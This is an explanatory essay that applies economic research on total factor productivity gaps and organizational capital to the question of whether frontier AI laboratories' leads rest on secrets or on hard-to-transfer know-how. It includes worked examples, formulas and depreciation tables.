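# Organizational Capital as an Explanation of AI Laboratories' Leads

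## Productivity gaps between similar firms, and the question they raise about AI laboratories

Organizational capital is the productive know-how that a firm holds collectively, in its teams, routines, tools and working agreements. Economists use the idea to help explain why firms that make the same product from similar inputs differ widely in how much they produce, and why these differences last for years even as competitors try to copy the leaders. The idea may also apply to frontier AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day.

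A frontier laboratory combines computing power, data, algorithms and staff. The computing power, or compute, comes from data centres full of specialised chips. The data are the text, code, images and worked tasks that a model learns from. The algorithms are the procedures that turn data into a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, the model weights, to improve its outputs. The staff choose what to try, write the software that spreads a training job over thousands of chips, and work out why jobs fail. A laboratory has a nine-month lead if its best model precedes a rival's model of equal capability by nine months.

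People who follow the industry disagree about what a lead consists of. Some think it rests on a few algorithmic secrets, which are private findings about how to build or train models, simple enough to explain briefly and usable by any competent rival who learns them. A spy or an engineer who changes employers could then take those secrets to a rival. Others think it rests on know-how that no single employee holds in full, so a thief would get only part of it. Some doubt that the laboratories have much of either. The technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote that they have "no moat or defensibility except access to capital" (reported in Fortune, 2025), which implies that any sufficiently rich company could do what they do.

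An early version of the question appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose members are very interested in AI. The post, *Are AGI labs building up important intangibles*, dates from about 2022, judging by the models used as examples in the replies. Its author started with the simple view that a new company needs only a decent dataset, a decent algorithm and a lot of compute, all of which money can buy. The author suspected that this view left out know-how, organizational practices, internal technical tools and relationships with outside partners, and asked whether these would keep a well-funded newcomer from catching up.

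The answers leaned towards "not much, yet". One respondent pointed out that Anthropic had built the infrastructure for training large models in less than a year, starting with only its people's experience. EleutherAI, which the respondent described as a group of talented amateurs with little money, had trained a model with about 20 billion parameters (weights), using a change to the standard architecture that Google's much larger PaLM also used. The same respondent still guessed that established laboratories would gain bigger advantages as the work became more complicated. Neither example settles much. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so their experience may have been the intangible the question was about. EleutherAI's model was well over an order of magnitude smaller than PaLM, so it is evidence about how hard it is to enter the field but weak evidence about the frontier.

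Economists have far more data on this kind of question for ordinary industries than for AI laboratories. They have measured productivity gaps between producers of bread, concrete, cardboard boxes and sheet steel, where the technology is old and few trade secrets remain.

### Total factor productivity

Productivity is output divided by input, and the difficulty is that firms use several inputs at once. Output per worker is easy to compute but misleading, because a firm with more machinery will usually produce more per worker even if it runs no better. Total factor productivity (TFP) avoids this by dividing output by a combined index of all the measured inputs. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, the standard survey of the subject, starts from a production function

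Y = A × F(K, L, M)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, M is materials and A is TFP. With the most common functional form, Cobb-Douglas, this rearranges to

A = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c)

The exponents are output elasticities, so b is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by one per cent and nothing else changes. Researchers estimate them by regression or set them equal to each input's share of total cost, which is valid if the firm minimises its costs and doubling every input doubles output.

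In an example with three bakeries, the exponents are 0.2 for capital, 0.3 for labour and 0.5 for materials. The second bakery has twice as many ovens as the first and the same number of workers, and it uses 30 per cent more flour to bake 31 per cent more bread. Its output per worker is 31 per cent higher, but so is its input index (2^0.2 × 1.3^0.5 = 1.31), so its TFP is the same. Its workers produce more only because they have more ovens and flour. The third bakery also bakes 31 per cent more bread than the first with 30 per cent more flour, but with the same number of ovens and workers. Its input index is only 14 per cent higher than the first bakery's, so its TFP is about 15 per cent higher. The formula does not identify what makes the third bakery more productive.

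TFP is therefore a residual, and Syverson describes it as in some ways "a measure of our ignorance". Anything that raises output but isn't counted as an input ends up in A, including better recipes, more diligent workers, a cleverer layout, luck, and accounting errors. Organizational capital, if it exists, would be part of A too.

### How large the gaps are

The most cited figure comes from Syverson's study of American manufacturing plants in 1977. He compared plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of total factor productivity (TFP) within four-digit industries, a classification narrow enough to treat saw-blade manufacturing as its own industry. The average gap in the natural logarithm of TFP was 0.651. Since e^0.651 is 1.92, the more productive plant made almost twice as much from the same measured inputs. The gap had a standard deviation of 0.173 across industries, so an industry one standard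 deviation above the average had a ratio of about 2.3. Hsieh and Klenow, whose results Syverson reports, found average ratios above 5 in China and India.

The American ratio of 1.92 is old, but economists still use it. *Staged Entry* (2025), a theoretical paper on how firms enter markets, uses it and another estimate from the same period to set the spread of productivity in its model.

Two saw-blade factories may be less alike than their shared classification implies, so it helps to look at studies of a few very similar workplaces, where researchers can measure far more about each one. *What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) describes a study by Chew and colleagues of 41 operating units in one food division of an American corporation. The units used essentially the same technology and made nearly identical products for very similar customers, yet the most productive unit produced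 three times as much from the same inputs as the least productive. After the researchers controlled for local labour conditions, local market size, unionization, equipment age, product quality and local monopoly power, the top unit was still twice as productive as the bottom one.

This case matters for the argument about laboratories because all 41 units had the same owner. No patent, confidentiality agreement or locked door kept the worst unit from copying the best, and head office had every reason to spread the best unit's methods. If a few secrets that fit on a sheet of paper had explained the gap, a memo should have closed most of it. The evidence comes from only one company, and the controls can't have captured everything about a kitchen's circumstances, but secrecy still seems unlikely to explain the gap.

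Gibbons and Henderson report research on profits by Hawawini and colleagues, which measured how much of the variation in business performance comes from stable features of the firm and how much from its industry. Firm effects mattered a great deal, but they fell by 35 to 54 per cent, depending on the measure, when the researchers dropped the top two and bottom two performers in each industry. Lasting differences between firms are therefore largely differences between the extremes and everyone else, and a study of frontier laboratories selects firms at one extreme.

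### How long the gaps last

A gap that closed within a year would need no special explanation. One plant had a good year, another had a strike. To measure persistence, economists regress each plant's TFP this year on its TFP last year, both in logarithms and relative to the industry:

log A(t) = ρ × log A(t−1) + shock

The coefficient ρ (rho) is the fraction of last year's gap that remains on average. Syverson puts the usual estimates at about 0.6 to 0.8. The half-life of a gap, the time it takes for half of it to disappear, is ln 0.5 / ln ρ, which is 1.4 years at 0.6 and 3.1 years at 0.8. After five years, 8 per cent of the original gap remains at 0.6 and 33 per cent at 0.8.

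These half-lives probably understate how long the real differences last. Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992), in *Productivity Dynamics in Manufacturing Plants*, followed American plants in 23 industries through the manufacturing censuses of 1972, 1977, 1982 and 1987. They ranked the plants of each industry by TFP, divided them into fifths, and recorded where each plant stood in later censuses. Of the plants in the top fifth in 1972, 61 per cent were in the top fifth again in 1977. Ten years on, 42 per cent were still there, and 58 per cent were in the top two fifths. (These shares give more weight to plants with more employees.)

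If log productivity followed the regression equation exactly, with ρ at 0.8 and normally distributed shocks, about 34 per cent of top-fifth plants would still be in the top fifth after five years and about 24 per cent after ten, barely above the 20 per cent expected by chance. Actual persistence is higher, most likely because a plant's measured productivity in any year combines a durable component with substantial one-year noise. The noise lowers the year-to-year coefficient, but the durable component is still visible a decade later. Part of the mismatch also comes from the weighting, because large plants change position less. When plants are counted equally, the share of the 1972 top fifth that was in the top two fifths in 1982 drops from 58 to almost 47 per cent, and that count treats plants that had closed or changed industry as having left the top two fifths.

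Baily and colleagues also asked what kind of process could produce such a pattern, and their four candidates are worth having in mind for any industry:

- Each plant draws a fresh random level of productivity every year, or the data contain random errors. Rankings would then reshuffle constantly, and today's leader would be no likelier than anyone else to lead tomorrow.
- Luck strikes the growth of productivity instead of its level. Leaders would tend to stay ahead, since nothing pulls them back, and the spread between plants would keep widening.
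- A plant embodies the technology of the year in which its owner built it. New plants would enter at the top and sink as newer ones arrived.
- Plants differ in some lasting way that has nothing to do with their age.

None of these accounts fitted the data perfectly, but the technology-of-the-year account fitted badly. Plants in the second fifth in 1972 were more likely to move up than down by 1977, and new plants did not cluster at the top. Plants belonging to high-productivity firms tended to be productive, as one would expect if whatever makes plants productive spreads more easily within a firm than between firms. The paper interprets the results as consistent with well-managed plants staying on top for long periods.

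Many plants also changed rank. Of the plants in the bottom fifth in 1972, 30 per cent had reached the top two fifths five years later, though errors in the data will have produced some of these jumps. Leading plants were also less likely to keep their positions in the 1980s. The paper connects this with the strong dollar, which exposed American manufacturers to much harder foreign competition, and with the arrival of foreign-owned plants in the United States. Persistence is therefore a matter of degree and may weaken when an industry is changing quickly, and few industries have changed as quickly as AI.

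### Whether the gaps are real

Four objections could make the gaps an illusion, or at least something other than a difference in how well firms work.

Most datasets record what a plant earned and leave out how many units it made. A plant that charges high prices because it has no local competitor will look efficient. In logarithms, the measured quantity is

revenue productivity = price + physical productivity

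and a high value may come from either term. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, got round this by using the few industries in which the census does record physical output and the product is nearly uniform, among them cardboard boxes, white pan bread and sugar. The objection predicts that the gaps should shrink once prices are out of the picture. They grew. As Gibbons and Henderson report the figures, the standard deviation of revenue productivity was 22 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm) and that of physical productivity was 26. The reason is that efficient plants charge less, so their low prices hide part of their advantage. If log productivity is roughly normal, 26 log points implies a ratio of about 1.95 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, very close to Syverson's 1.92 from a different sample.

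The same research, as summarised in Syverson's *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (2012), found that even in these near-commodity industries, a shift in demand for a plant's product affected its chance of survival four times as much as an equal shift in its physical productivity. New plants were technically more efficient than established ones but sold only a fraction as much, because they had not yet built up customers. Baily and colleagues, who measured productivity by revenue, had found that new plants start with rather low productivity and take about ten years to reach the average. Young plants charge lower prices, so some of that gain probably came from rising prices. An established firm's advantage can therefore come from its customer base, and revenue figures do not distinguish this from skill in production.

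Hsieh and Klenow raise a different problem with measuring productivity by revenue. If demand has a constant price elasticity and returns to scale are constant, a more efficient firm will expand and cut its price until it earns the same revenue per unit of input as everyone else. In an undistorted market, revenue productivity (with cost shares as the exponents) should therefore show no spread, however much firms differ in skill. Any spread must come from distortions that stop good firms from growing or keep bad ones alive, such as taxes, subsidies, or banks that lend only to the well connected. On this reading, much of the ratio of 5 in China and India reflects who could get inputs, which is close to Evans's claim about the laboratories.

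*Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity* (Foster, Grim and colleagues, 2017) tested this reading on American plants by comparing two measures. Under the reading's assumptions, the first should reflect obstacles, and the second, estimated from regressions, should reflect only a firm's own efficiency and demand. The two were highly correlated and had a similar spread. The first also predicted plants' survival and growth at least as well as the second, which would be odd if it reflected only obstacles. The simplest conclusion is that the assumptions (constant returns to scale and constant elasticity of demand) fail, and that ordinary revenue productivity partly reflects how good a plant is. It is less clear how far this applies to China and India, where the obstacles may well be larger.

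Unmeasured inputs are harder to rule out. Labour is often measured by head count and capital by book value, so a plant with abler workers or better-maintained machines will show a higher residual. Syverson accepts this as a limit of the method, though focused studies can narrow the problem. Ichniowski and colleagues, whom Gibbons and Henderson cite, studied 36 steel finishing lines and still found large differences after controlling for more than 25 technological features, including the age of the equipment, the width of the line and the quality of the incoming steel. In semiconductor manufacturing, Macher and Mowery found that production yields and cycle times varied about three times as much between firms as between factories of the same firm. These studies rule out many explanations, but no list of controls is complete. Organizational capital is itself an unmeasured input, however, so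 attributing the gap to unmeasured inputs is compatible with attributing it to know-how.

The remaining worry is selection, because weak plants close and disappear from the data, which distorts both the estimated exponents and the apparent persistence. Econometricians have developed several corrections, and Van Biesebroeck found very similar spreads with all five techniques he compared on Colombian clothing firms. Disney and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by following British manufacturing establishments that existed in 1982 and looking only at the survivors. The gap in log TFP between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 1.48 in 1982, a ratio of 4.4. Among establishments still operating in 1987 it was 0.81, and by 1991 it was 0.66, a ratio of 1.9. Exit and catching-up together removed more than half of the gap in nine years, after which it narrowed very slowly.

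### Why competition does not close them

Competition seems to narrow productivity gaps between firms without eliminating them. An inefficient bakery should lose customers to an efficient one. Across 443 American manufacturing industries, Syverson found that median productivity was higher and the spread smaller where buyers could more easily switch between producers. He then studied ready-mixed concrete, which is too heavy to haul far, so each region forms its own market. Regions with a lot of construction support many plants close together, which gives buyers more choice. In those regions the worst plants were more productive, the average was higher and the spread was smaller. But Gibbons and Henderson note that considerable differences remained even in quite competitive markets, and Eslava and colleagues found that the spread of productivity in Colombia increased during a period of market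 reforms.

A simple model in Syverson's survey gives the reason why gaps can survive. Each producer earns

profit = R(A, L, D) − wL − f

where R is revenue, A the producer's productivity, L its labour, D the state of the industry, w the wage and f a fixed cost. The crucial assumption is that revenue rises with size at a diminishing rate, because costs climb as a plant is pushed harder or because selling more means cutting the price. The best producer therefore stops growing before it has taken the whole market, and this leaves room for worse ones. Newcomers pay a one-off cost s before they learn how productive they will be. They then draw a value of A at random, and start producing only if it is above the threshold at which profit reaches zero. Entry continues until the expected profit from a draw equals s. The industry settles down with a range of productivity levels above the threshold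 and nobody below it. Stiffer competition raises the threshold, which is exactly the pattern in concrete.

The model shows that producers can differ in productivity even with free entry. It doesn't explain why a plant that draws low productivity can't raise it by imitating a more productive plant, because it fixes each producer's productivity at birth. Syverson calls this assumption the model's greater limitation and adds that firms plainly do act to raise their productivity.

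### Whether the gaps are widening

Some economists argue that imitation has become harder. *The Best versus the Rest*, a 2016 OECD working paper by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, reported that the most productive firms in each industry worldwide had pulled away from the others since the early 2000s, and linked this to a slower spread of technology from leaders to followers. In Akcigit and Ates's model of the United States economy, a decline in the flow of knowledge from leading firms to those behind them accounts for much of the fall in business creation and the rise in market concentration over recent decades.

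The evidence that these gaps are widening is weaker than the evidence that they exist. *Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown* (2025) found that the productivity difference between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles of its data fell by 12 per cent between 2003 and 2015, a period in which the OECD study found divergence. Productivity rose by 15 per cent at the 10th percentile and by only 2.5 per cent at the 90th. The two results need not conflict, since the 90th percentile of one sample may lie far below the best few per cent of firms in the world, and the middle of an industry can converge while a handful of firms pull ahead. That handful is the group relevant to AI laboratories, but the evidence does not support a general claim that leaders everywhere are becoming harder to catch.

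### What productivity would mean for a laboratory

The natural analogue of TFP for a frontier laboratory is the capability it gains from a given combination of compute, data and staff. If two laboratories used the same compute and data and had equally many, equally able researchers, but produced models of different quality, they would differ in productivity in the same sense as the bakeries with the same ovens.

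Capability, however, has no natural unit like loaves of bread. "Twice as capable" has no clear meaning, because a benchmark score depends on which questions the test contains. The usual solution is to hold capability fixed and compare how much compute laboratories need to reach it. If one laboratory needs half as much compute as another to train an equally good model, its algorithms are twice as efficient. Multiplying a laboratory's compute by this efficiency gives its effective compute. A laboratory with 100 units of compute and an efficiency of 1 therefore has the same effective compute as one with 50 units and an efficiency of 2.

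The example shows why a lead does not by itself establish a productivity gap. A laboratory may be ahead because it gets more from each chip or because it has more chips, and only the first resembles the gap between the kitchens. Converting a productivity gap into a lead in time requires a growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute quadruples every year at every laboratory. A laboratory that is twice as efficient as a rival with the same compute will then be half a year ahead, since ln 2 / ln 4 is 0.5. On the same assumption, the ordinary gap between a good and a bad American factory, a ratio of 1.92, would give a lead of between five and six months.

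*Keeping up with the GPTs*, an analysis by the research organization Epoch AI, lists the ways a laboratory with less compute could stay competitive. It could improve its algorithms and data faster than rivals with more compute, replicate their innovations, or train on the outputs of their models (distillation). The last two mainly help it catch up, and only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them. Epoch AI adds that a technique changes the relative standing of two laboratories only if it helps the one with less compute much more than the other. If both become ten times as efficient, the ratio between them stays the same.

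A lasting lead in this sense is not enough to show whether its source is secrets or know-how. A laboratory could hold a steady six-month lead through a run of secrets, each of which leaks after six months and by then has a successor. A thief who took the current secret would gain only half a year, and the question would be why one laboratory keeps finding new ones. Similarly, the year-to-year coefficient for factories shows that the same plants stay ahead, but not whether they do so with the same methods.

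The objections to TFP apply more strongly to AI laboratories. A laboratory's revenue depends on its brand, its prices and its sales contracts with large companies, so it is a poor guide to how well the laboratory trains models, just as revenue was a poor guide to productivity in bread-making. The unmeasured inputs are larger. Failed runs and small experiments can use more compute than the final training run, and laboratories rarely publish either figure. A model trained partly on a rival's outputs also uses an input that no accounts record. Release decisions introduce selection, because outsiders can compare only the models that a laboratory chooses to show. Finally, Syverson could average over 443 industries, but a ranking of frontier laboratories has perhaps ten entries, too few for a meaningful 90th percentile, and there are only a few years of data on whether gaps close.

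## What organizational capital is, and how it differs from a secret

Organizational capital can explain an otherwise unexplained productivity gap, rather than just name it, only if it is something that a firm can build up and lose, and that an outsider could look for without starting from the gap. Economists have defined it in several ways since 1980, and they disagree mainly about where the know-how is held: in what managers have learned about their staff, in repeated ways of working, in a particular plant, or partly in a few key employees. Where it is held determines how much of it a thief or a departing engineer could take from an AI laboratory.

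### What a firm learns about its workers

*Organization Capital* (Prescott and Visscher, 1980) defines organizational capital as the information a firm accumulates about its employees, teams and production processes. A firm produces this information while it produces its goods. A bakery that tries out a new recruit, for example, gets some bread from him and also learns whether he is better at the ovens or at the counter. The information can include which workers suit which tasks or work well together, and Prescott and Visscher also count the skills that staff learn on the job.

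QuantEcon's *Organization Capital*, a lecture that works through the paper with computer code, sets out the matching of workers to tasks in steps. Each recruit has an aptitude θ (theta). If θ is positive he suits a job that needs repeated attention to detail, and if it is negative he suits a job with broad duties. Nobody knows θ when the firm hires him, so he starts in a trial job, where each period a supervisor observes

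z = θ + noise

After n periods the best estimate of his aptitude is

m = (sum of the n observations) / (π + n)

Here π is larger when recruits differ less from one another. The firm gives a recruit the first job if m is positive and the second if it is negative. If recruits vary as much as the noise does (π = 1), this rule puts 25 per cent of them in the wrong job after one period of watching, 15 per cent after four and 10 per cent after nine. Each extra period reduces the share of mistakes, but by less than the period before.

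A growing firm has less time to observe recruits in the trial job, because it has to fill the two main jobs sooner. In QuantEcon's illustration, a tenth of the staff leave each period and half of all staff are in the trial job. A firm of constant size can observe each recruit for about 5.6 periods, and it puts about 13 per cent of them in the wrong job. A firm growing by 20 per cent a period can observe each recruit for only 1.4 periods and misplaces about 22 per cent. At 80 per cent growth, the firm has no time to observe anyone and assigns people by guesswork.

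Fast growth is therefore expensive for a reason that more money doesn't remove. A rich newcomer that hired a thousand able engineers in a month would know very little about who should do what. The cost would disappear if firms could move this information freely, by merging or by poaching each other's staff, so the theory has to explain why they can't. In QuantEcon's examples, a person who is productive in one firm may be less so in another that makes the same product, because she knows the first firm's computer system, whom to ask when something breaks, and how to deal with its buyers.

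The argument is weaker when people move together. In the model, a firm loses what it knows about a team when the team dissolves, but a team that leaves intact keeps that knowledge. Anthropic's founders probably brought some organizational capital with them from OpenAI.

### Routines

*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Winter and Nelson, 1982) places a firm's know-how in what its people do together. Its central concept is the routine, a repeated pattern of coordinated action that a firm can perform without any one member knowing all of it. A routine is to an organization roughly what a skill is to a person. Firms "remember by doing," in the words of AcaWiki's summary of the book, which means that they retain a routine by continuing to perform it.

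In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) distinguished the nominal routine, the written description of a procedure, from the true routine, the behaviour that actually recurs. A bakery's recipe card may call for forty minutes in the oven, while the bakers take the loaves out when the crust sounds right and the person at the counter warns them of a rush. Someone who photographs the card gets only the nominal routine. The true routine may differ in ways the bakers haven't noticed, which is one source of causal ambiguity, or uncertainty about which of a firm's features cause its success.

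Winter and Nelson built this on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, which is what people can do but cannot fully write down. Winter cites some later support from psychology. He regards an experiment on pairs of people by Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) as compelling evidence that well-practised coordination between people rests on procedural memory, the kind that stores skills. The result may not extend to a company of several thousand, though. Winter also quotes the psychologists Bargh and Chartrand, who found that behaviour becomes automatic when people repeat the same mental steps often and in the same circumstances. If so, a laboratory should have its firmest routines in the small experiments it runs constantly, and weaker ones in its largest training runs, which are rare and differ each time.

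Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected in 2005 that routines are not legitimate explanations, because explanations in social science should rest on individuals and their choices. Winter replied in part that the 1982 book did have an account of individuals, as people with habits and skills acquired through experience rather than as perfect calculators. He also accepted that managers design many routines deliberately. The objection has some force as a demand for more detail, but it doesn't affect the question about laboratories. Individuals could hold all the knowledge that makes up a routine and still be unable to carry it out alone, just as no member of an orchestra can play a symphony alone.

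### Knowledge that belongs to a plant

Atkeson and Kehoe tried to put a number on the idea. Atkeson and Kehoe (2002), in *Measuring Organization Capital*, described it as organization-specific knowledge that a firm builds up with experience, and modelled it at the level of the plant. A plant with capital k and labour l produces

y = z × A^(1−ν) × F(k, l)^ν

where z is a productivity level common to all plants, A is the plant's own productivity, and ν (nu) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly returns diminish as the plant gets bigger. The plant's organizational capital is its A together with its age. Every year that it operates, A changes by a random factor whose likely size depends on age. A plant that shuts down loses its capital for good.

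In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, a new plant starts with a blueprint for the best technology available at the time, but with little built-up knowledge of how to use it. Anyone can get the blueprint by paying a manager to spend a period preparing it, so the model has no secrets. Older plants can still be ahead of newer ones that have better blueprints, because they have built up more knowledge of how to use their own. Much of the disagreement about AI laboratories is about how much of their lead comes from better blueprints and how much from years of using them.

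Atkeson and Kehoe estimated how much manufacturing plants learn from how the plants grow. Between birth and the age of twenty, a generation of American plants increased its share of the manufacturing labour force about sevenfold. More productive plants are larger in the model, so this growth implies some twenty years of substantial learning. Between 1959 and 1999, labour received 72.9 per cent of the sector's output and physical capital an estimated 18.4 per cent, which left 8.7 per cent unaccounted for. Atkeson and Kehoe attributed about 4 per cent of output to organizational capital, and valued the stock of it at two-thirds of the stock of physical capital. The published version, *Modeling and Measuring Organization Capital* (2005), estimates that, net of new investment, owners receive more than one-third as much from organizational capital as from physical capital.

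These figures are rough. The unexplained 8.7 per cent of output depends on an assumed return on financial assets of 5.7 per cent a year. It would be 11.4 per cent if the return were 4 per cent, 5.1 per cent if the return were 8 per cent, and zero if the return were 11.25 per cent. For American non-financial corporations as a whole, the same method leaves only 2.7 per cent unexplained. The inference from plant size is also doubtful, because Foster and colleagues found that new plants can be small for lack of customers. In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, a plant that hires more people because more buyers have heard of it looks the same as one that has learned to work better, so their estimate probably includes some value that comes from the customer base.

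### Capital that staff can take with them

Atkeson and Kehoe treated the know-how as belonging to the organization itself, and noted that another line of research places it in the workers. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou, in *Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, published in 2013, combined the two. In their model the capital resides in a firm's key talent, meaning the managers and technical staff it can't do without, but how productive it is depends on the match between those people and that firm. Output is

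y = θ × K + θ × e^ε × O

where K is physical capital, O is organizational capital, θ is here a productivity level common to all firms, and ε (epsilon) is the firm's own efficiency in using O.

Key staff can leave and take part of the know-how to a new firm, so the owners have to pay them at least what it would be worth there. Suppose the know-how is worth 100 inside the firm and 70 in a new one. The staff can claim 70 and the shareholders keep 30. If new firms become better at using it, so that it would be worth 90 elsewhere, the shareholders' part falls to 10, although nothing inside the old firm has changed. In the full model, staff leave only once the outside value exceeds the inside value by a large enough margin, because by waiting they may get an even better opportunity.

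Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou tested one implication of this, that investors should see firms with a lot of organizational capital as riskier and demand higher returns for holding their shares. Among American listed firms between 1970 and 2008, the fifth with the most organizational capital relative to their industry returned 4.7 percentage points a year more than the fifth with the least. Other explanations are possible, but Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou also found that firms with more organizational capital paid their executives more relative to assets (1.29 against 0.57 per cent), as one would expect if staff can claim part of the returns on that capital.

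An engineer's very high salary is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory's lead rests on secrets. She may earn it because she knows something that could be written on a page, or because a project would stall for months without her.

### Its place among other intangible assets

Organizational capital is one part of intangible capital, which covers all non-physical assets that yield future output. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth*, drew up a list of such assets for the United States. They counted spending as investment if a firm made it in order to raise output in a later period, and set these amounts and rates:

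| Class of asset | Examples | Investment, 2000–03 ($ billion a year) | Assumed loss of value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computerized information | Software | 173 | 33% |
| Scientific R&D | Industrial laboratories | 231 | 20% |
| Non-scientific R&D | Films, designs, new financial products | 237 | 20% |
| Brand equity | Advertising with lasting effects | 161 | 60% |
| Firm-specific resources | Staff training, managers' time spent improving the firm | 425 | 40% |

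The total, over $1.2 trillion a year, was more than the $893 billion firms spent on buildings and equipment. The largest class is firm-specific resources, which Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou say corresponds to their concept of organizational capital. The estimate for this class is also among the least certain. Corrado and colleagues estimated managers' time partly from the revenues of management consultants and the number and cost of executives, and they acknowledge that the result is imprecise.

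Organizational capital is easier to distinguish from related ideas in principle than in a firm's accounts. Human capital is the skill of a person, and a general skill, such as writing fast code for AI chips, is worth about the same to any employer who needs it. Human and organizational capital overlap in skills that are worth much more in one firm than elsewhere. Knowledge is tacit when the person who has it can't fully put it into words. A cheesemaker who works alone may have a great deal of tacit knowledge but no organizational capital. A written checklist isn't tacit, but it can be part of a firm's organizational capital if getting a hundred people to follow it takes practice. A patent is a published description of an invention with a legal right to exclude others from using it, and its owner can sell it whole. A brand consists of customers' beliefs, so a firm could in theory replace all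 its staff and keep its brand.

The Center for Global Enterprise's *Organizational Capital, A CEO's Guide to Measuring and Managing Enterprise Intangibles* (2016) describes organizational capital as the asset that makes other assets productive, including machines, patents, brands and human capital. It adds that competitors cannot easily imitate this asset, which therefore gives its owners a lasting advantage. The claim of a lasting advantage needs its own evidence, because even when know-how is slow to build, a rival may build a different but equally good stock of it, and may do so faster.

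### How fast a newcomer could catch up

Economists estimate a stock of this kind with the perpetual-inventory method, which treats know-how like a warehouse that loses part of its contents every year:

stock = (1 − depreciation) × last year's stock + this year's investment

Firms don't report what they invest in organizational capital, so Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou estimated it from selling, general and administrative expenses (SG&A), which firms do report. SG&A covers the costs of running a business other than those of making the product, such as office salaries, training, consultants and information technology. They adjusted these expenses for inflation and assumed that the stock of organizational capital loses 15 per cent of its value each year.

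SG&A is a flawed measure of know-how. It includes spending that builds none, such as the cost of an overstaffed head office. Accountants in different industries put different things into it, so Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou compared each firm only with others in its industry. It also leaves out what people learn while making the product, which is the main source of know-how in Prescott and Visscher's theory. SG&A is an even worse measure for AI laboratories, because much of the relevant learning comes from research and experiments, and companies usually report the salaries and computing costs for these under other headings.

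The proxy does carry some information. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou read the annual reports of 100 randomly chosen firms, 50 from the top fifth by measured organizational capital and 50 from the bottom fifth. In the top group, 48 per cent listed the loss of key personnel as a risk, against 20 per cent in the bottom group. Firms with more measured capital were also more productive and spent almost twice as much on information technology relative to their assets. They scored higher in a survey of management quality too, though that relationship was only marginally statistically significant.

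The depreciation rate matters more than any of this for the question of leads. Suppose an incumbent has spent 100 a year for so long that its stock of organizational capital has stopped changing, while a newcomer starts from nothing and spends 200 a year. The incumbent's spending exactly replaces what it loses, so its stock is 100 divided by the depreciation rate, or 667 at 15 per cent and 200 at 50 per cent.

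| End of year | Incumbent, 15% | Newcomer, 15% | Incumbent, 50% | Newcomer, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 667 | 370 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 667 | 515 | 200 | 350 |
| 4 | 667 | 637 | 200 | 375 |
| 5 | 667 | 742 | 200 | 388 |

At 15 per cent the newcomer draws level after about 4.3 years, and at 50 per cent it needs only one. In general, a newcomer that spends m times as much as the incumbent catches up after

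t = ln(1 − 1/m) / ln(1 − depreciation)

years. When m is 2, this is the time in which the incumbent's existing stock would lose half its value. A newcomer that only matches the incumbent's spending never quite draws level, but after five years 44 per cent of the original gap remains at the slow rate and 3 per cent at the fast one. Know-how that becomes obsolete quickly is thus a weak barrier, because most of what the incumbent learned in earlier years no longer counts.

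Nobody knows the right depreciation rate with much confidence. Corrado and colleagues wrote that relatively little is known about how fast intangibles lose value, and they assumed 40 per cent a year for firm-specific resources. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou equate their own measure with the same class of resources but depreciate it at 15 per cent. At 40 per cent, the newcomer would need 1.4 years. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou report that their results hold for any rate from 10 to 50 per cent, but those results concern which firms have more of the capital than others in their industry. The size of the stock still depends on the rate, and the same annual spending of 100 gives a stock of 1,000 at 10 per cent and 200 at 50 per cent.

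The simple formula also probably understates the time a newcomer needs to catch up, because it assumes that twice the money builds twice the know-how. Prescott and Visscher's example of a firm that hires too fast to watch its recruits suggests otherwise. In Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou's own model, one cost rises with the 3.2th power of the rate of investment, so investing twice as fast makes that cost about nine times as large (2^3.2 = 9.2). They chose 3.2 to make the model fit other data and did not measure it directly.

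If laboratory know-how loses half its value in a year, a laboratory that stays ahead for many years must do so through its current spending or by getting more from each unit of spending, because the know-how it built up earlier would be too small to explain the lead.

### Four tests

Whether a particular advantage is a secret or a piece of organizational capital depends on how it would travel. These questions help to sort one from the other:

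1. Could someone write the advantage on a page, so that a competent rival could use it from the page alone?
2. Could one departing employee carry all of it to a new employer?
3. Would the rival's results improve within weeks?
4. Does the advantage survive when staff turn over and when the field moves to a new technique?

For a pure secret, the answers are yes, yes, yes and no. A secret doesn't survive turnover because anyone who leaves may tell a rival, and a new technique makes it useless. For pure organizational capital, the answers are no, no, no and yes. The answers also depend on the rival, since a one-page description that is enough for Google DeepMind may be useless to a company that has never trained a large model.

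Few real advantages are pure, as some examples from a frontier laboratory show:

| Advantage | Usable from a page | One leaver carries it | Rival gains in weeks | Survives turnover and new techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line training trick | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large training codebase | No | The files, but not the skill to change them | Rarely | Partly |
| Log of failed experiments | Only its main lessons | A copy of it | Often | Turnover yes, new techniques mostly no |
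| Habit of testing changes one at a time | As a description only | No | No | Yes |
| Model weights | No | A copy of them | Yes, with code and chips | Turnover yes, new techniques no |

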